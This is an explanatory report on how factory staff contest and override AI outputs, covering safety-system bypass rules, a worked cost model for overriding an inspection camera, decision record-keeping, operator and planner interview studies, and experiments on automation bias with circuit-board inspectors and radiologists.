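A safety function is a control meant to keep a hazard from causing harm. In HSE's terms, a trip detects that equipment has left its safe limits and returns it to a safe state, while an interlock blocks an action that might start a hazard, whether a person or the control system attempts it. On the circuit-board line, for example, a trip could cut the oven's heaters above a fixed temperature, and an interlock could stop the placement machine when somebody opens its cover.

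Safety devices protect people when the operator or the software is mistaken. If an operator could disable one whenever she disagreed with it, the protection would depend on the judgement it is supposed to back up, and her colleagues would lose their protection too. An override should therefore let anyone trigger an emergency stop but not prevent one, since a needless stop only loses production.

The most developed rules are those for chemical plants and similar sites, where the international standard IEC 61511 covers "safety instrumented systems", the sensors, logic and valves that carry out safety functions. HSE's *Discipline guidance* recognises the standard as good practice for the process industry. Guards on a placement machine fall under machinery law instead, but the process rules show how an override can be controlled.

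A bypass temporarily disables a safety device, often for testing or maintenance. IEC 61511, as quoted by the trade website Instrumentation Tools, allows a plant to keep running with a device in bypass only if a hazards analysis has determined the compensating measures. Kenexis, a process-safety consultancy, stresses that a bypass also needs a time limit. In Norway's petroleum industry, Havtil's *§ 26 Safety systems* requires companies to set compensating measures in advance, and its guidance gives reduced activity and a full shutdown as examples. The rule also requires relevant staff to know the status of every safety system at all times.

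*Bypassing Safety Controls* (2024), published by the British trade association BFPA, tells workers to get authorisation before they disable safety equipment, depart from procedures or cross a barrier. HSE expects sites to have procedures for authorising, securing, recording, monitoring and reviewing overrides, and for resetting the device afterwards.

An operator can still contest a safety function under such rules, but the equipment stays in its safe state while she does. Suppose the oven's safety trip cuts the heaters and she thinks its sensor reads too high. She cannot turn the heat back on, even if this ruins the boards inside. A maintenance engineer reviews her challenge by comparing the trip's sensor with the oven's control sensor, a check that HSE lists among its measures against sensor failures. If the trip's sensor has drifted, he replaces it and the line restarts.

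If the new sensor won't arrive until evening, a manager might authorise a four-hour bypass with a second thermometer and somebody watching it, provided a hazard analysis has already found this sufficient. If the sensor is right and the operator thinks the limit is too cautious, she is asking for a change to the safety function. Competent people then have to assess the change and verify that the oven is still safe.

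It helps to keep production software separate from safety functions. HSE wants protective systems to be sufficiently independent of process control, and it regards a learning system that directly controls a process as "novel", so the site has to assess the risks. The reason for separation still holds, although the guidance dates from when parts of a basic safety standard were still drafts and learned models were far less common. If one model both tuned the oven's speed and triggered its emergency shutdown, it would be hard to let operators freely override the speed control without weakening the shutdown.

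Even in the petroleum industry, which has strict rules, a Havtil survey found that some operators have more mature practices than others for overseeing AI systems and assessing their possible effects on safety.

### What an override is worth

For ordinary product decisions, a factory can estimate whether overriding the camera saves money. In an example with invented rates, 1% of a batch of 10,000 boards are defective. The camera catches 95% of the defective boards and wrongly rejects 2% of the good ones. Inspectors then release 80% of the wrongly rejected boards, but also 10% of the correctly rejected ones. The fractions below are averages over many such batches.

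| | Defective boards | Good boards |
|---|---|---|
| In the batch | 100 | 9,900 |
| The camera passes | 5 | 9,702 |
| The camera rejects | 95 | 198 |
| Inspectors release | 9.5 | 158.4 |
| Scrapped after inspection | 85.5 | 39.6 |
| Shipped after inspection | 14.5 | 9,860.4 |

Of the 293 boards the camera rejects, 198 (68%) are good. Even a fairly accurate camera rejects this many good boards because they outnumber defective ones by 99 to 1. Inspectors release about 158 of the good boards, but they also release some defective ones, which raises the number of defective boards that reach customers from 5 to about 14.5.

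Let S be the cost of scrapping a good board and E the cost of shipping a defective one. If the factory would otherwise scrap every rejected board, and inspection itself costs nothing, overriding pays when

158.4 × S > 9.5 × E, or E/S < 16.7

If scrapping a good board costs €20, overriding the decision to scrap saves money as long as an escaped defect costs less than about €333. At €1,000 per escaped defect, the factory would save €3,168 on good boards and lose €9,500 on defective ones. It should then require an electrical test before releasing any rejected board, or stop releasing rejected boards.

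The limit of 16.7 is the product of two ratios:

(80% / 10%) × (198 / 95) = 8 × 2.08

The 8 measures how well inspectors distinguish wrong rejections from right ones, and the 2.08 is the number of wrong rejections for each right one. An explanation improves the economics only by raising the 8. If a heat map helps inspectors release 5% of the defective boards instead of 10%, the limit doubles to about 33. If it only leads them to release more good and defective boards in the same proportion, the limit does not change. Inspectors who released boards at random would be worth having only if an escaped defect cost less than about twice as much as a scrapped good board.

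A better camera lowers the second ratio. If it wrongly rejected only 0.5% of good boards, it would make about 50 false calls, and the limit would fall to 4.2 with the same inspectors. An override rule that saved money with the old model could lose money with the new one, so the factory has to repeat the calculation after each update.

Inspection also costs something. If r is the cost of examining one rejected board, the condition becomes

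E/S < 16.7 − 30.8 × r/S

If examining a board costs a tenth as much as scrapping a good one, the limit is about 13.6. If it costs more than 54% as much, overriding cannot save money. Manual inspection is also of limited use as a fallback, because with the camera off, inspectors would have to examine 10,000 boards instead of 293, about 34 times as many.

The factory must also decide which rejections should count against the assembler. Suppose all 293 do. Removing those the inspectors released would lower the count to about 125, of which 40 would still be wrong. When an inspector suspects a false call but isn't sure enough to ship the board, the factory can scrap it without counting it against the assembler. Leaving a board out of the score can require less evidence than shipping it, because only shipping a doubtful board puts a customer at risk.

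The calculation also matters for assigning blame. Inspectors release about 168 boards from the station, of which 9.5, or 6%, are defective. A supervisor who sees only customer complaints will learn of the 9.5 defective boards but not the 158 good ones. The supervisor may also blame inspectors for the 5 defective boards that the camera passed and nobody at the station saw.

### Reconstructing a past decision

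The assembler may contest his score weeks later, when the boards are gone and engineers have replaced the model, so his reviewer must be able to recreate what the system did at the time. Faubel and colleagues describe much of what this requires under the name MLOps, the tools and practices for managing machine-learning models in operation. They want sensor data to carry timestamps, locations, equipment numbers, sensor settings and collection conditions. They also describe stores for details such as each model's training data, and software that keeps numbered versions of models and their parameters.

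Engineers keep such records to trace faults and maintain models. A factory that already does so would have to add mainly the human actions and the later uses of each result:

| Record | Example for one board | What a reviewer can check |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Original image, time, camera number and settings | Whether the image shows a reflection |
| Sensor condition | Last calibration, firmware version | Whether the camera was reliable that day |
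| Processing | Version of the program that crops and filters images | Whether processing distorted the measurement |
| Model | Version number, parameters, training data | Which model produced the score |
| Decision rule | Cut-off of 0.50 and the person who approved it | Whether the system followed the rule then in force |
| Output | Score of 0.71 and the explanation shown | What the inspector saw |
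| Human action | Release, time and reason | Whether somebody had already corrected the decision |
| Later uses | One reject added to the assembler's count | Whether the correction reached his score |

The reviewer first runs the stored image through the stored model. If the score is 0.71 again, allowing for small rounding differences between computers, the record is probably complete. She can then change one thing at a time. Masking the reflection in the image might reduce the score to 0.30, which would point to the camera as the cause. If the score stays high, she might look at the cut-off or ask for another measurement.

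She should not simply use the current model. If it gave the old image a score of 0.42, below the cut-off, that would not show that the system broke its own rules in March, or which of the two models is right about the board. It would give her a reason to look further, much as a disagreement between equally accurate models would.

Keeping every image takes a lot of storage. Assuming 5 megabytes per image, 10,000 boards need 50 gigabytes, while the 293 rejected ones need only about 1.5. Storing only the rejects would be enough for the assembler, since those are the boards in his score. But if a customer returned a board that the camera had passed, nobody could find out why it had passed. A factory might therefore keep the images of passed boards, or at least a sample of them, until the warranty ends.

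A log of overrides that records names and times could become another way to rate inspectors, and Guillen and Teodoro warn that surveillance can have a chilling effect on workers. The factory could show supervisors only totals and reserve names for a reviewer deciding a particular case.

### From an upheld challenge to a correction

Each challenge needs a record too, listing the decision it concerns, the grounds, any new evidence, the reviewer's name, the deadline and the outcome with reasons. If the reviewer upholds the challenge, somebody has to find the cause, which may not be the model. Maintenance staff have to deal with a reflection, and a process engineer has to correct a badly chosen cut-off. If the count includes boards that the inspector released, a programmer can correct it, but only a manager can decide to stop using the count for pay. Sending all upheld challenges to the data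 scientists would leave most of these problems unfixed.

When the model is at fault, engineers may add the disputed boards to its training data. The electronics manufacturer in Faubel and colleagues' study manually starts retraining its inspection models every few months, using a growing data set. A false call could therefore recur for months after an inspector has proved it wrong. In the meantime, the factory could send the affected type of connector straight to manual inspection.

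Retraining on challenges can also make the model miss more defects. In the batch above, 6% of the boards that inspectors released were defective, so labelling every released board "good" would teach the model some of the inspectors' mistakes. And since people at the station see only rejected boards, nearly all the new examples would push the model towards rejecting less. To balance them, engineers need examples of defective boards that the camera passed. Only 5 of the 9,707 passed boards were defective, so engineers would have to examine about 1,900 to find one. Concentrating on boards that scored just under the cut-off, and adding customer returns, should turn up more for the same effort.

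Before a corrected model replaces the old one, engineers can run it in shadow mode, where it scores real boards but controls nothing. They can compare its false calls and missed defects with the old model's, and check that it gets the disputed boards right. Faubel and colleagues report that users usually trust a model more when they help choose it, often in discussion with the data scientists, although this slows updates.

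The factory also has to correct earlier decisions affected by the same fault. If a reviewer finds that a reflection began on the day somebody moved the camera, the factory can use the stored equipment numbers and times to identify every board the reflection may have affected. It can then recalculate the scores of the assembler who complained and of colleagues on other shifts who didn't know they had grounds to complain.

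## Interviews and prototype trials with operators and planners

Correcting a fault in this way depends on someone noticing and reporting it. Researchers have asked operators and planners what would help them do so, and watched some of them use prototypes. To contest an output, a person has to understand it, disagree with it, and get something changed as a result. An operator may understand a forecast but have no reason to doubt it, or be sure it is wrong but have nobody to tell.

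### The EXPLAIN project

Most of the evidence about operators comes from EXPLAIN, a publicly funded project that ran from May 2022 to April 2025. Its 15 partners in Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden included the automation company ABB, the pulp producer Södra and the mining company Boliden. They worked on eight uses of AI, mainly in process industries, where a plant continuously turns one material into another. Project teams visited plants, built prototypes and tested them with the people who would use them.

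The EXPLAIN Project's *Human-Centered Explainable AI for Process Industries*, a guidebook based on this work, also covers inspection in electronics manufacturing. It lists information that inspection operators need, including which criterion a product failed, which part caused the failure and where that part is in the image. The list also includes what data the model is based on, who labelled the data, who developed the model and when it was last updated. Several of these items are also on Ploug and Holm's list for patients, but the failed criterion is not. Of the listed items, it is the closest to the justification that the circuit-board inspector needs.

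For one such inspection task, the companies Prodrive and Marantz-Electronics built a prototype that combined a heat map with a picture of a defect-free component. Users found the picture very helpful, which fits Rožanec and colleagues' result with similar labelled images. Users also suggested that an odd heat map could reveal an image the model had misread, which engineers could then add to the training data. This would let users object to a decision based on its explanation and have their objection lead to a correction, but the guidebook reports no test of the idea.

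In a 2024 study by Dix and colleagues, which the guidebook summarises, operators at a German power plant wanted the AI to alert them to anomalies and leave any action to them. This arrangement makes the software easy to override, because an operator can ignore an alert she disagrees with, but it does not help her with anomalies that the software misses.

### Forecasts in a copper mine and a pulp mill

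Zhang, Brorsson and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Centered Explainable-Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, tested a forecasting dashboard with eight control-room operators from a copper mine and six from a paper mill. At the mine, the model forecast copper concentration in flotation, a process that separates copper minerals from ground rock. At the mill, it forecast the Kappa value, which indicates how much lignin (the substance that binds wood fibres) remains in the pulp. Besides the forecast, the dashboard showed the precision of earlier forecasts, the sensor readings, and a matrix of how much weight the model gave to each sensor. The operators used it in a separate room because a trial in the control room might have interfered with the process.

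Most participants did not understand the matrix at first glance. Those who knew little about AI often thought that an important sensor must measure a cause, so they were puzzled that Kappa was important for forecasting Kappa. At the mine, the model also used variables that operators never work with, such as the day of the month. At both sites, people sometimes mistook the precision ranges for acceptable process limits.

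Participants had a more basic misunderstanding about what the model could do. It only made forecasts, but most believed that it adjusted the important values to improve the results, and a few thought it could act on the process directly, for instance by changing the dose of chemicals. Zhang and colleagues suggest that operators were thinking of the automatic controls they already used. They warn that this misunderstanding could make people passive, or afraid to give feedback in case it disturbed the process. Operators therefore need to know what the software controls before they can tell whether there is anything to override.

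Some participants understood the matrix but thought the model prioritised the wrong sensors. This is the clearest disagreement in any of the trials, but the researchers did not establish who was right. The model may have missed a physical cause or found a useful pattern that operators do not look for.

The researchers recommend explanations that match operators' mental models, and suggest that showing the variables operators consider essential helps even if the model relies on others. That might increase trust, but it would hide the mismatch that gave these operators grounds to object. Such disagreements could then become rarer even though the mismatch remained.

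Brorsson, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Explainability in Time Series Models*, describe a harder test that the same 14 operators took. The researchers covered the forecast with a piece of paper and asked each operator to work out from the explanations what the model had predicted. Only four people, two from each industry, relied on explanations such as the sensor weights. The others mostly read the sensors they watch every day and predicted where the process was heading. (The paper gives totals of seven and six for this test, which do not match its groups of six and eight, but on either count fewer than a third used the explanations.)

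Operators who are asked to predict a model's forecast may predict the process instead. Suppose Kappa is about to rise and the model wrongly forecasts a fall. An operator who says "rise" fails the test, although she is right about the pulp. If the model had been right, she would have passed without understanding it. Brorsson and colleagues therefore recommend balancing correct and incorrect forecasts in such tests. The operator who fails because the model is wrong is also best placed to contest it, since she has reached her own view from the sensors. The paper does not report what operators did when their predictions differed from the model's.

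All eight mine operators struggled to find the information they wanted during this test. Follow-up questions revealed that the interface did not show some sensors they normally take into account. If the model did not use those sensors either, the operators had evidence that was missing from its inputs, which can be enough to overrule a decision.

### Past cases as counterfactuals

Operators already have their own way of checking a forecast. Zhang, Methnani and colleagues observed and interviewed ten control-room operators during their shifts at two Swedish pulp and paper plants for *Designing Explainable and Counterfactual-Based AI Interfaces for Operators in Process Industries*. When Kappa drifts, the operators plot up to the last eight hours of related variables and look for an obvious cause. If they find none, they look back weeks, months or even a year for a similar situation and see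 what worked then.

The researchers built a prototype around this habit. Kappa should be about 30, so they set a target band from 27 to 32. The software searches past data for the five most similar cases that fall inside the band and displays them next to the current forecast. A bar chart compares the weight the model gave each sensor in the past and current cases.

One of these past cases may differ from the present in many ways, whereas a conventional counterfactual changes as little of the input as possible. But because the past case happened, an operator can look up what the crew did. Like other counterfactuals, it cannot by itself prove that the current forecast is wrong.

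Five operators from one plant tried the prototype in February 2024. They answered questions about the displays, with help from a facilitator, then investigated a forecast and filled in a survey. On a seven-point scale, all five rated their understanding of feature importance a six, and four rated the counterfactuals a six. Four said the two together best helped them understand why the model made its prediction. For deciding what to adjust, three chose the counterfactuals alone and one chose both.

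The power-plant operators in Dix and colleagues' study rated feature importance as the most helpful display because it could guide a field operator to a fault. They also valued counterfactuals, which in this study showed what a normal signal would have looked like. Which explanation is better therefore seems to depend on whether someone is looking for a fault or choosing an adjustment.

High ratings are weak evidence of understanding. In the hidden-forecast test, most operators did not use the explanations when they had a task to complete. The ratings came from different people and prototypes, so the results do not contradict each other, but a survey alone would not have revealed the problem.

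In the pulp prototype, some sensor numbers also did not match their descriptions, both in the model and on the screen. The researchers discovered this too late to fix it and told participants to treat the prototype as a mock-up. An operator who saw a strange value could not tell whether the forecast, the process or the sensor label was wrong, so the trial provides little evidence about whether the displays help people catch a bad forecast.

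Some participants were dissatisfied when the readings from a past case did not closely match the current ones. To judge a past case, participants said they would need to know when it happened, whether a figure came from a process sensor or the laboratory, and what outside events had affected the plant. Without this information, an operator cannot easily answer a colleague who says that last year's case was different.

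### Feedback that operators would use

In *eXplainable AI Interfaces With (and for) Expert Operators*, Hashmati, Wärnberg and colleagues (2025) had pulp operators help design ways to reply to a forecast. They interviewed five operators, held workshops with six, and had three newcomers evaluate the result. Twelve different people took part in all. The interviewees had used an earlier AI interface with a feedback feature, which had been unsuccessful.

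Participants wanted brief, direct exchanges, like those with a colleague. One suggested that the system ask a counter-question or propose an alternative. Another expected the two sides to try to agree, since it is often hard to know whose idea is better. Above all, participants wanted to see that their input had an effect, and expected to lose interest if it didn't.

In the workshops, operators doubted the value of simply rating a forecast, because a rating helped the AI but not the people running the process. One compared it to sending feedback "somewhere where you do not know where it ends up". Liu makes the same complaint about hospitals that do not have to reply to the challenges they receive.

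They preferred a forecast they could change. For example, an operator who knows that the incoming wood chips are unusually wet can drag "moisture" onto the graph, and the software recalculates the forecast. She can also try out an action, such as adding alkali, before doing it in the plant. She can then indicate whether the forecast moved too much or too little, mark a stretch of it as higher or lower than she expected, and add a comment. Colleagues can later read the comment alongside the forecast as it stood at the time.

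This resembles the what-if access that Freiesleben et al. and Huang and Grote recommend, but it also lets the operator supply a fact the model did not have. If the model lacked only that fact, the new forecast settles the disagreement within seconds. But if the model underestimates the effect of moisture, the new forecast will also be wrong, and somebody has to change the model.

Retraining a complex model can take hours or days, according to the EXPLAIN Project guidebook, and the electronics manufacturer in Faubel and colleagues' study retrained only every few months. An operator's shift may end long before her objection has any effect. Participants in the mine and mill trials asked for an easy way to give feedback and for information on how it affected the model.

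Hashmati and colleagues propose displaying statistics on how much feedback has improved the model. Operators liked this, but the statistics show only an average improvement. An operator would need a reply to her own comment to learn whether anybody accepted her objection, or why they rejected it.

The design also lets operators choose among several models, and developers gradually replace the ones that operators stop using. The researchers compare this to natural selection. Operators gain real influence without paperwork, but they might pick the model that agrees with them rather than the most accurate one. Developers could check for this by comparing each model's popularity with its errors.

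Operators' feedback can be wrong. The guidebook warns that operators may label similar situations differently, and recommends giving more weight to experienced people and sometimes accepting feedback only from qualified ones. That makes sense for training data, but it would be a mistake to decide which challenges to hear the same way, because a new inspector with a good gauge reading is right about the board regardless of her experience. A factory could weight its training labels this way and still answer every challenge.

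The three evaluators were generally positive, but they worked through invented scenarios on a clickable mock-up, and their comments did not change a working model. The study therefore shows what might make operators willing to object, but not whether objecting would improve the forecasts.

### Seven questions about explanation

An explanation that suits a pulp operator may be useless to a safety officer or a data scientist. *Assessing Model Requirements for Explainable AI* (Heider, Stegherr et al., 2023) offers a template for finding out what each group wants before anyone builds the model. The template is meant for models made of if-then rules, such as this invented one: "if the material is above 210 degrees and the line is running fast, lower the pressure by 2%".

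| Question | What the answer helps to decide |
|---|---|
| 1. How much explanation does each group want? | Its depth and frequency, and how much accuracy people would give up for it |
| 2. How do people within a group differ? | Whether to tailor explanations to individuals |
| 3. How many rules are too many? | The size of the model |
| 4. How complex can a rule's condition be? | Whether to use simple ranges or harder formulas |
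| 5. How much does it matter why a rule's boundary lies where it does? | Whether the training method needs explaining |
| 6. How complex can a rule's conclusion be? | Whether each rule can contain a more elaborate model |
| 7. What do people want to know about training? | What to disclose about the data and who was responsible for them |

The researchers tried the template in interviews with people in various roles at the manufacturer REHAU, where software was to help operators set machines. They concluded that the answers were useful for designing the model behind such software. A rule-based model also suits contestation, because the software can list the past examples that a rule covers and show the rule's expected error. An operator who distrusts a 210-degree setting could check whether it is based on only a few production runs.

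However, the template is about understanding, and none of its seven questions covers what should happen when somebody thinks a rule is wrong. A factory using the template could add an eighth question about who may change a rule and what evidence they would need.

### Planners and their scheduling software

Production planners have more time than control-room operators to question software, and may want to know more about how it reached its answer. Heider, Albrecht and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing stakeholder perspectives on the explainability of AI solutions*, gave a 31-question survey to all eleven planners responsible for a multinational manufacturer's German sites. Researchers from the company and the university were there to clarify questions, and promised that no manager would see individual answers.

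The planners already used a simple scheduling program that gave them very little information about its results, and they had to adjust its schedules by hand every day. They told the researchers that without explanations they would recheck every proposal or ignore the proposals altogether. The researchers link this scepticism to the missing explanations and designed the survey to find out what a replacement should provide. But the program was also too limited for many of the planners' tasks, so better explanations might only have made it clearer why its schedules needed correcting.

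The survey covered two tasks. The first is repairing the schedule quickly when a delivery fails to arrive, because the factory uses just-in-time logistics and the missing parts hold up planned jobs. The second is the daily planning of jobs about to enter the "frozen zone", a period of three to ten days for which the order of jobs is meant to stay fixed. Six planners would not trust a repaired schedule without additional information, and eight would not trust a daily plan without it.

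For repairs, none of the eleven planners would trust the software on past success alone. Three also wanted a description of each new schedule, seven wanted both that description and an explanation of how the software had found the schedule, and one would not trust it even with both. For daily planning, all eleven would trust software with a good record if it described the schedule and explained how it had found it.

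They had fairly specific questions:

- Eight wanted to know why a schedule might break a constraint and still be worth choosing.
- Nine attached high or very high importance to learning why the software had found nothing better.
- Seven wanted to see the three best schedules when there were several valid ones.
- Eight wanted to hear if the software had found its answer only near the end of its run, so that they could let it search for longer. Two more wanted the timing every time.

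Eight participants also asked for a detailed description of the algorithms, but nine wanted information about the search to fit in a tooltip, the small box that appears when a user points at something on the screen. One planner suggested meeting both requests by logging a full description without displaying it. A planner in a hurry would then have a short explanation for an override, and a later reviewer would have the complete record.

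Some explanations help planners contest a decision more than others. Suppose the software postpones a job because a part has not arrived, but the planner can see the lorry carrying it in the yard. If the explanation names the missing part, she can correct the mistake at once. Heider and colleagues observe that planners can usually verify such hard constraints quickly, but find preferences, such as avoiding frequent schedule changes, much harder to assess. They also expect planners to need extensive training to benefit from SHAP, one of the most common explanation methods in the manufacturing literature.

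Three planners felt that such systems posed an acute threat to their own jobs, and two expected one within 10 to 15 years. Seven thought AI would give their plant a competitive advantage for at least 10 to 15 years. The paper's abstract is more positive, reporting that all eleven saw AI as protecting the site. Its conclusion that planners generally do not fear for their jobs is hard to reconcile with the five who did.

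Those who felt safe gave reasons such as the shrinking workforce, the need for supervision, and knowledge that the company's computers do not have. Each time a planner corrects a schedule and explains why, she puts some of that knowledge into the system. If she believes this knowledge protects her job, she has a reason to fix the schedule but leave the comment box empty. The survey does not show whether anyone would do this, but a manager who wants honest corrections would have to say what the company will do with them.

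### Who took part and what they could test

| Study | People and method | Understanding an output | Disagreeing with it | Changing something |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, mine and mill | 14 operators, interviews with a working dashboard | Examined, with many misreadings | Some rejected the model's priorities | Only requested |
| Brorsson and colleagues | The same 14, hidden forecasts | Tested through a task | Not examined directly | Not examined |
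| Zhang and colleagues, past cases | 10 operators interviewed, 5 tried a prototype | Questions and self-ratings | Barely, because of the wrong sensor names | Not examined |
| Hashmati and colleagues | 12 operators, interviews, workshops and mock-ups | Part of the interviews | Operators helped design ways to express it | Discussed, but only simulated |
| Heider and colleagues, template | Interviews at REHAU | The main subject | Not among the seven questions | Not among the seven questions |
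| Heider and colleagues, planners | 11 planners, survey | Stated needs | Only as conditions for trust | Not examined |

The four studies of operators are less independent than they look. Three come from the EXPLAIN project, all four include pulp operators, and Emmanuel Brorsson of ABB is an author of each. Employees of Södra and Boliden are among the other authors. These partnerships gave researchers access to control rooms that outsiders would rarely get. They may also explain why the researchers asked so often about trust and adoption. When the aim is trust and adoption, an operator who ignores the forecast is a problem to solve, even though she may be right.

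The groups were too small to estimate percentages for operators in general. The survey reached the whole planning team, so it is a good guide to what that team wants, but not to what planners at other companies want. Almost all the findings also rely on what people said they would do. A planner who says she would never trust an unexplained schedule may accept one when a production line has stopped. The hidden-forecast test observed behaviour, but away from the running process and with nothing at stake.

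All participants in the operator and planner studies were prospective users of the software. The researchers did not ask what assemblers would need to dispute a score, or how the people whose shifts a planner arranges would question the schedule. The pulp operators wanted to speak to the AI more bluntly than they speak to colleagues, but an assembler who contests his score has to persuade a supervisor. The closest these studies came to rating workers was a proposed scoreboard that would make operators compete at giving feedback. The operators preferred a collaborative version, and one who called himself competitive said competition was unsuitable because they were all working towards the same goal.

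## Experiments and field data on correcting the machine

Operators and planners say they want explanations, but manufacturers also need to know whether explanations help staff choose which decisions to correct. A few experiments have measured this, and companies have records of staff overruling software in their daily work. Learning from either source requires a way to tell good overrides from bad ones.

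### Automation bias and its opposite

An inspector shows automation bias when she accepts a camera's wrong result without adequate checking, which lets the machine's error through. The opposite mistake, which researchers call algorithm aversion or under-reliance, is to reject a correct result and follow her own mistaken judgement, which adds a human error.

A count of overrides measures neither. Suppose a camera judges 1,000 boards and is wrong about 50. Two inspectors, Ana and Bea, each overrule it 50 times:

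| | Ana | Bea |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong results overruled (of 50) | 40 | 2 |
| Correct results overruled (of 950) | 10 | 48 |
| Override rate | 5% | 5% |
| Boards judged wrongly in the end | 20 | 96 |

Ana removes more than half of the errors and Bea nearly doubles them, yet they have the same override rate. That rate also matches the camera's error rate, so a manager might think both inspectors were doing well.

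*Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (Figliè, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers have not agreed on a correct acceptance rate, and describes three ways to decide whether people accept too many of a system's results. The crudest compares the acceptance rate with the system's accuracy. Both inspectors, Ana and Bea, pass this test because they accept 95% of results from a camera that is right 95% of the time. A better test is whether someone accepts wrong results more often than correct ones. Bea does, accepting 96% of the wrong results and 95% of the correct ones, whereas Ana accepts 20% of the wrong results and 99% of the correct ones.

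The third way also considers what the person would have decided alone. Experimenters can ask for a decision before showing the AI's advice and again afterwards. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026), a study of people checking drones for cyberattacks, uses two measures of this kind:

AI reliance = switches to correct advice / cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right

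Self-reliance = correct answers kept / cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong

Low self-reliance suggests automation bias, and low AI reliance suggests algorithm aversion. A factory usually can't calculate either measure, because the inspector sees the camera's result before she has formed a view. It could do so by occasionally asking for her decision on a board before showing her the camera's result.

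An interface that simply makes operators more trusting may lead them to accept bad advice instead of rejecting good advice. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), people rated their trust in an AI after each interaction. When the AI then disagreed with their first answer, those with more trust were much more likely to switch, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.95. Participants accepted the most bad advice when their trust was 9 or 10, and rejected the most good advice when it was below 5.

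### Circuit-board inspection at Siemens

The best factory evidence comes from *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024). In summer 2021, 56 workers at a Siemens factory in Zug, Switzerland, judged photographs of printed circuit boards on a screen like the one used for real inspections. Six ran out of time, and the researchers excluded two who had approved every board. The remaining 48 averaged almost 14 years of work experience and knew the products well.

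Every worker saw the same 200 images in random order, 172 of good boards and 28 of boards with missing, wrong or faulty components. They had 35 minutes to approve or reject them all. An AI model gave each image a quality score from 0 to 100. The instructions said that a score below 90 suggested a defect and that the model could make mistakes, but not how often it made them.

The researchers randomly assigned each worker to one of two conditions. In the "black-box" condition, workers saw the image and the score. In the "explainable" condition, they also saw a heat map marking where the board seemed to differ from a faultless one. Both conditions used the same model and scores.

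The main measure was balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of good boards approved + share of defective boards rejected)

Balanced accuracy gives the few bad boards as much weight as the many good ones, so mistakes about the bad boards still lower the score. Someone who approved every board would judge 86% of them correctly but have a balanced accuracy of 50%.

| | Model alone | Workers with score | Workers with score and heat map |
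|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 95.6% | 88.6% | 96.3% |
| Defective boards detected | 92.9% | 82.0% | 93.0% |
| Correct outputs followed | | 93.5% | 98.6% |
| Wrong outputs overruled | | 86.4% | 96.9% |
| Time per board | | 5.01 s | 4.88 s |

The heat maps raised balanced accuracy by 7.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 12.0) and did not slow the workers down. About 73% of the workers who had them did better than the model did alone. Workers who saw only the score did worse than the model on average, so the factory would have made fewer mistakes by following the model. This fits evidence cited by McLaughlin and Spiess (2024) in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* that algorithmic assistants "again and again fail to improve human decisions".

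The model's accuracy figures imply that it was wrong about only 5 of the 200 boards: it passed two defective ones and flagged three good ones. Combining this with the percentages gives the average worker's overrides:

| | Score only | Score and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs overruled (of 5) | 4.3 | 4.8 |
| Correct outputs overruled (of 195) | 12.7 | 2.7 |
| All overrides | 17.0 | 7.6 |
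| Share of overrides that were right | 25% | 64% |

With the heat maps, workers made on average about ten fewer bad overrides each and half a good override more. Most of the benefit came from people leaving correct results alone. A manager who saw only the override rate, which fell from 8.5% to 3.8%, might have thought that the heat maps had made workers complacent. In the worked cost example for the circuit-board line, the value of overriding depended on how much more often inspectors overrule wrong results than correct ones. Across all results in this experiment, the heat maps raised that ratio from about 13 to about 69.

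The evidence that heat maps help people catch the model's mistakes is weaker. The difference between 86.4% and 96.9% is statistically significant, but it is based on the same five images for every participant, and five others might have given a different result. The five images may not have included a misleading reflection like the one on the circuit-board line.

It is also unclear how much the heat maps worked as explanations. They showed people where to look, and a worker could then see whether a component was missing. People recruited online, who were not trained inspectors, gained almost as much from them (6.3 points). This suggests that the heat maps mainly made the image easier to search and that workers didn't need expert knowledge to evaluate the model's reasoning. Easier searching may be all that matters to an inspector, but it is weak support for the idea that understanding a model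 helps people contest it.

The task closely copied a real job, but it lasted little more than half an hour, and workers used only half of the roughly ten seconds they had per image. The experiment therefore does not show how they would inspect after months of production targets and thousands of correct results. Defects were also more common than on a normal line, which may have kept people alert. Workers who overruled the model did not risk blame for a later failure or have to persuade a supervisor, and none of them challenged a decision about their own performance. The experiment did not cover the assembler's problem.

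### The same test with radiologists

In 2024 Senoner and colleagues repeated the experiment with 113 radiologists in the United States, who looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Heat maps raised balanced accuracy from 79.1% to 83.8%. But radiologists detected 90.4% of lesions both with and without them, and those with heat maps overruled fewer of the model's wrong outputs, 50.8% against 57.7% for those without. They did better overall because they followed more of its correct outputs, 82.1% against 72.4%.

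Senoner and colleagues conclude that explanations help experts both to follow a correct model and to overrule a wrong one. The radiologists' results support only the first claim. Radiologists who saw explanations overruled fewer of the model's errors, but this might be chance, since the model was wrong about roughly five X-rays and the difference was about a third of an X-ray per radiologist. The task might also explain it, because a worker can usually see whether a component is missing, whereas a highlighted shadow on a lung may remain ambiguous and so make a radiologist more inclined to accept the model's answer.

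Senoner and colleagues also mention an earlier medical study in which explanations improved accuracy by only 1.5 points. Its participants saw some systematically biased models as well as an ordinary one, which Senoner and colleagues think may have reduced the participants' trust. That may explain the smaller gain, but people contesting a decision would need to recognise when a model is biased.

### Chat assistants, press lines and control rooms

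*Engaging with AI* (2025) measured how often people followed an AI's correct and incorrect suggestions, before and after they received different kinds of help. Visual explanations only slightly improved the balance between the two, and the paper warns that users may rely on these explanations without checking whether the suggestion is right. Showing the AI's confidence worked better, leading people to follow correct suggestions more often and incorrect ones less often. People still tended to follow some incorrect suggestions.

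More explanation is not necessarily safer. Figliè and colleagues cite research linking over-reliance to harder tasks and to more elaborate explanations, which could easily occur together in a plant. When a scheduling problem is difficult, a long explanation is harder to check and more likely to impress the person reading it.

In their own experiment, 134 industrial decision-makers completed three manufacturing tasks of increasing complexity, using either a dashboard or a chat assistant built on a large language model. The assistant reduced participants' reported mental workload and sped up the easier tasks, but both advantages shrank as the tasks became more complex. Neither interface consistently led to more accurate decisions, and participants did not prefer the assistant as the only basis for later decisions. Participants' self-rated data skills did not reliably change these effects.

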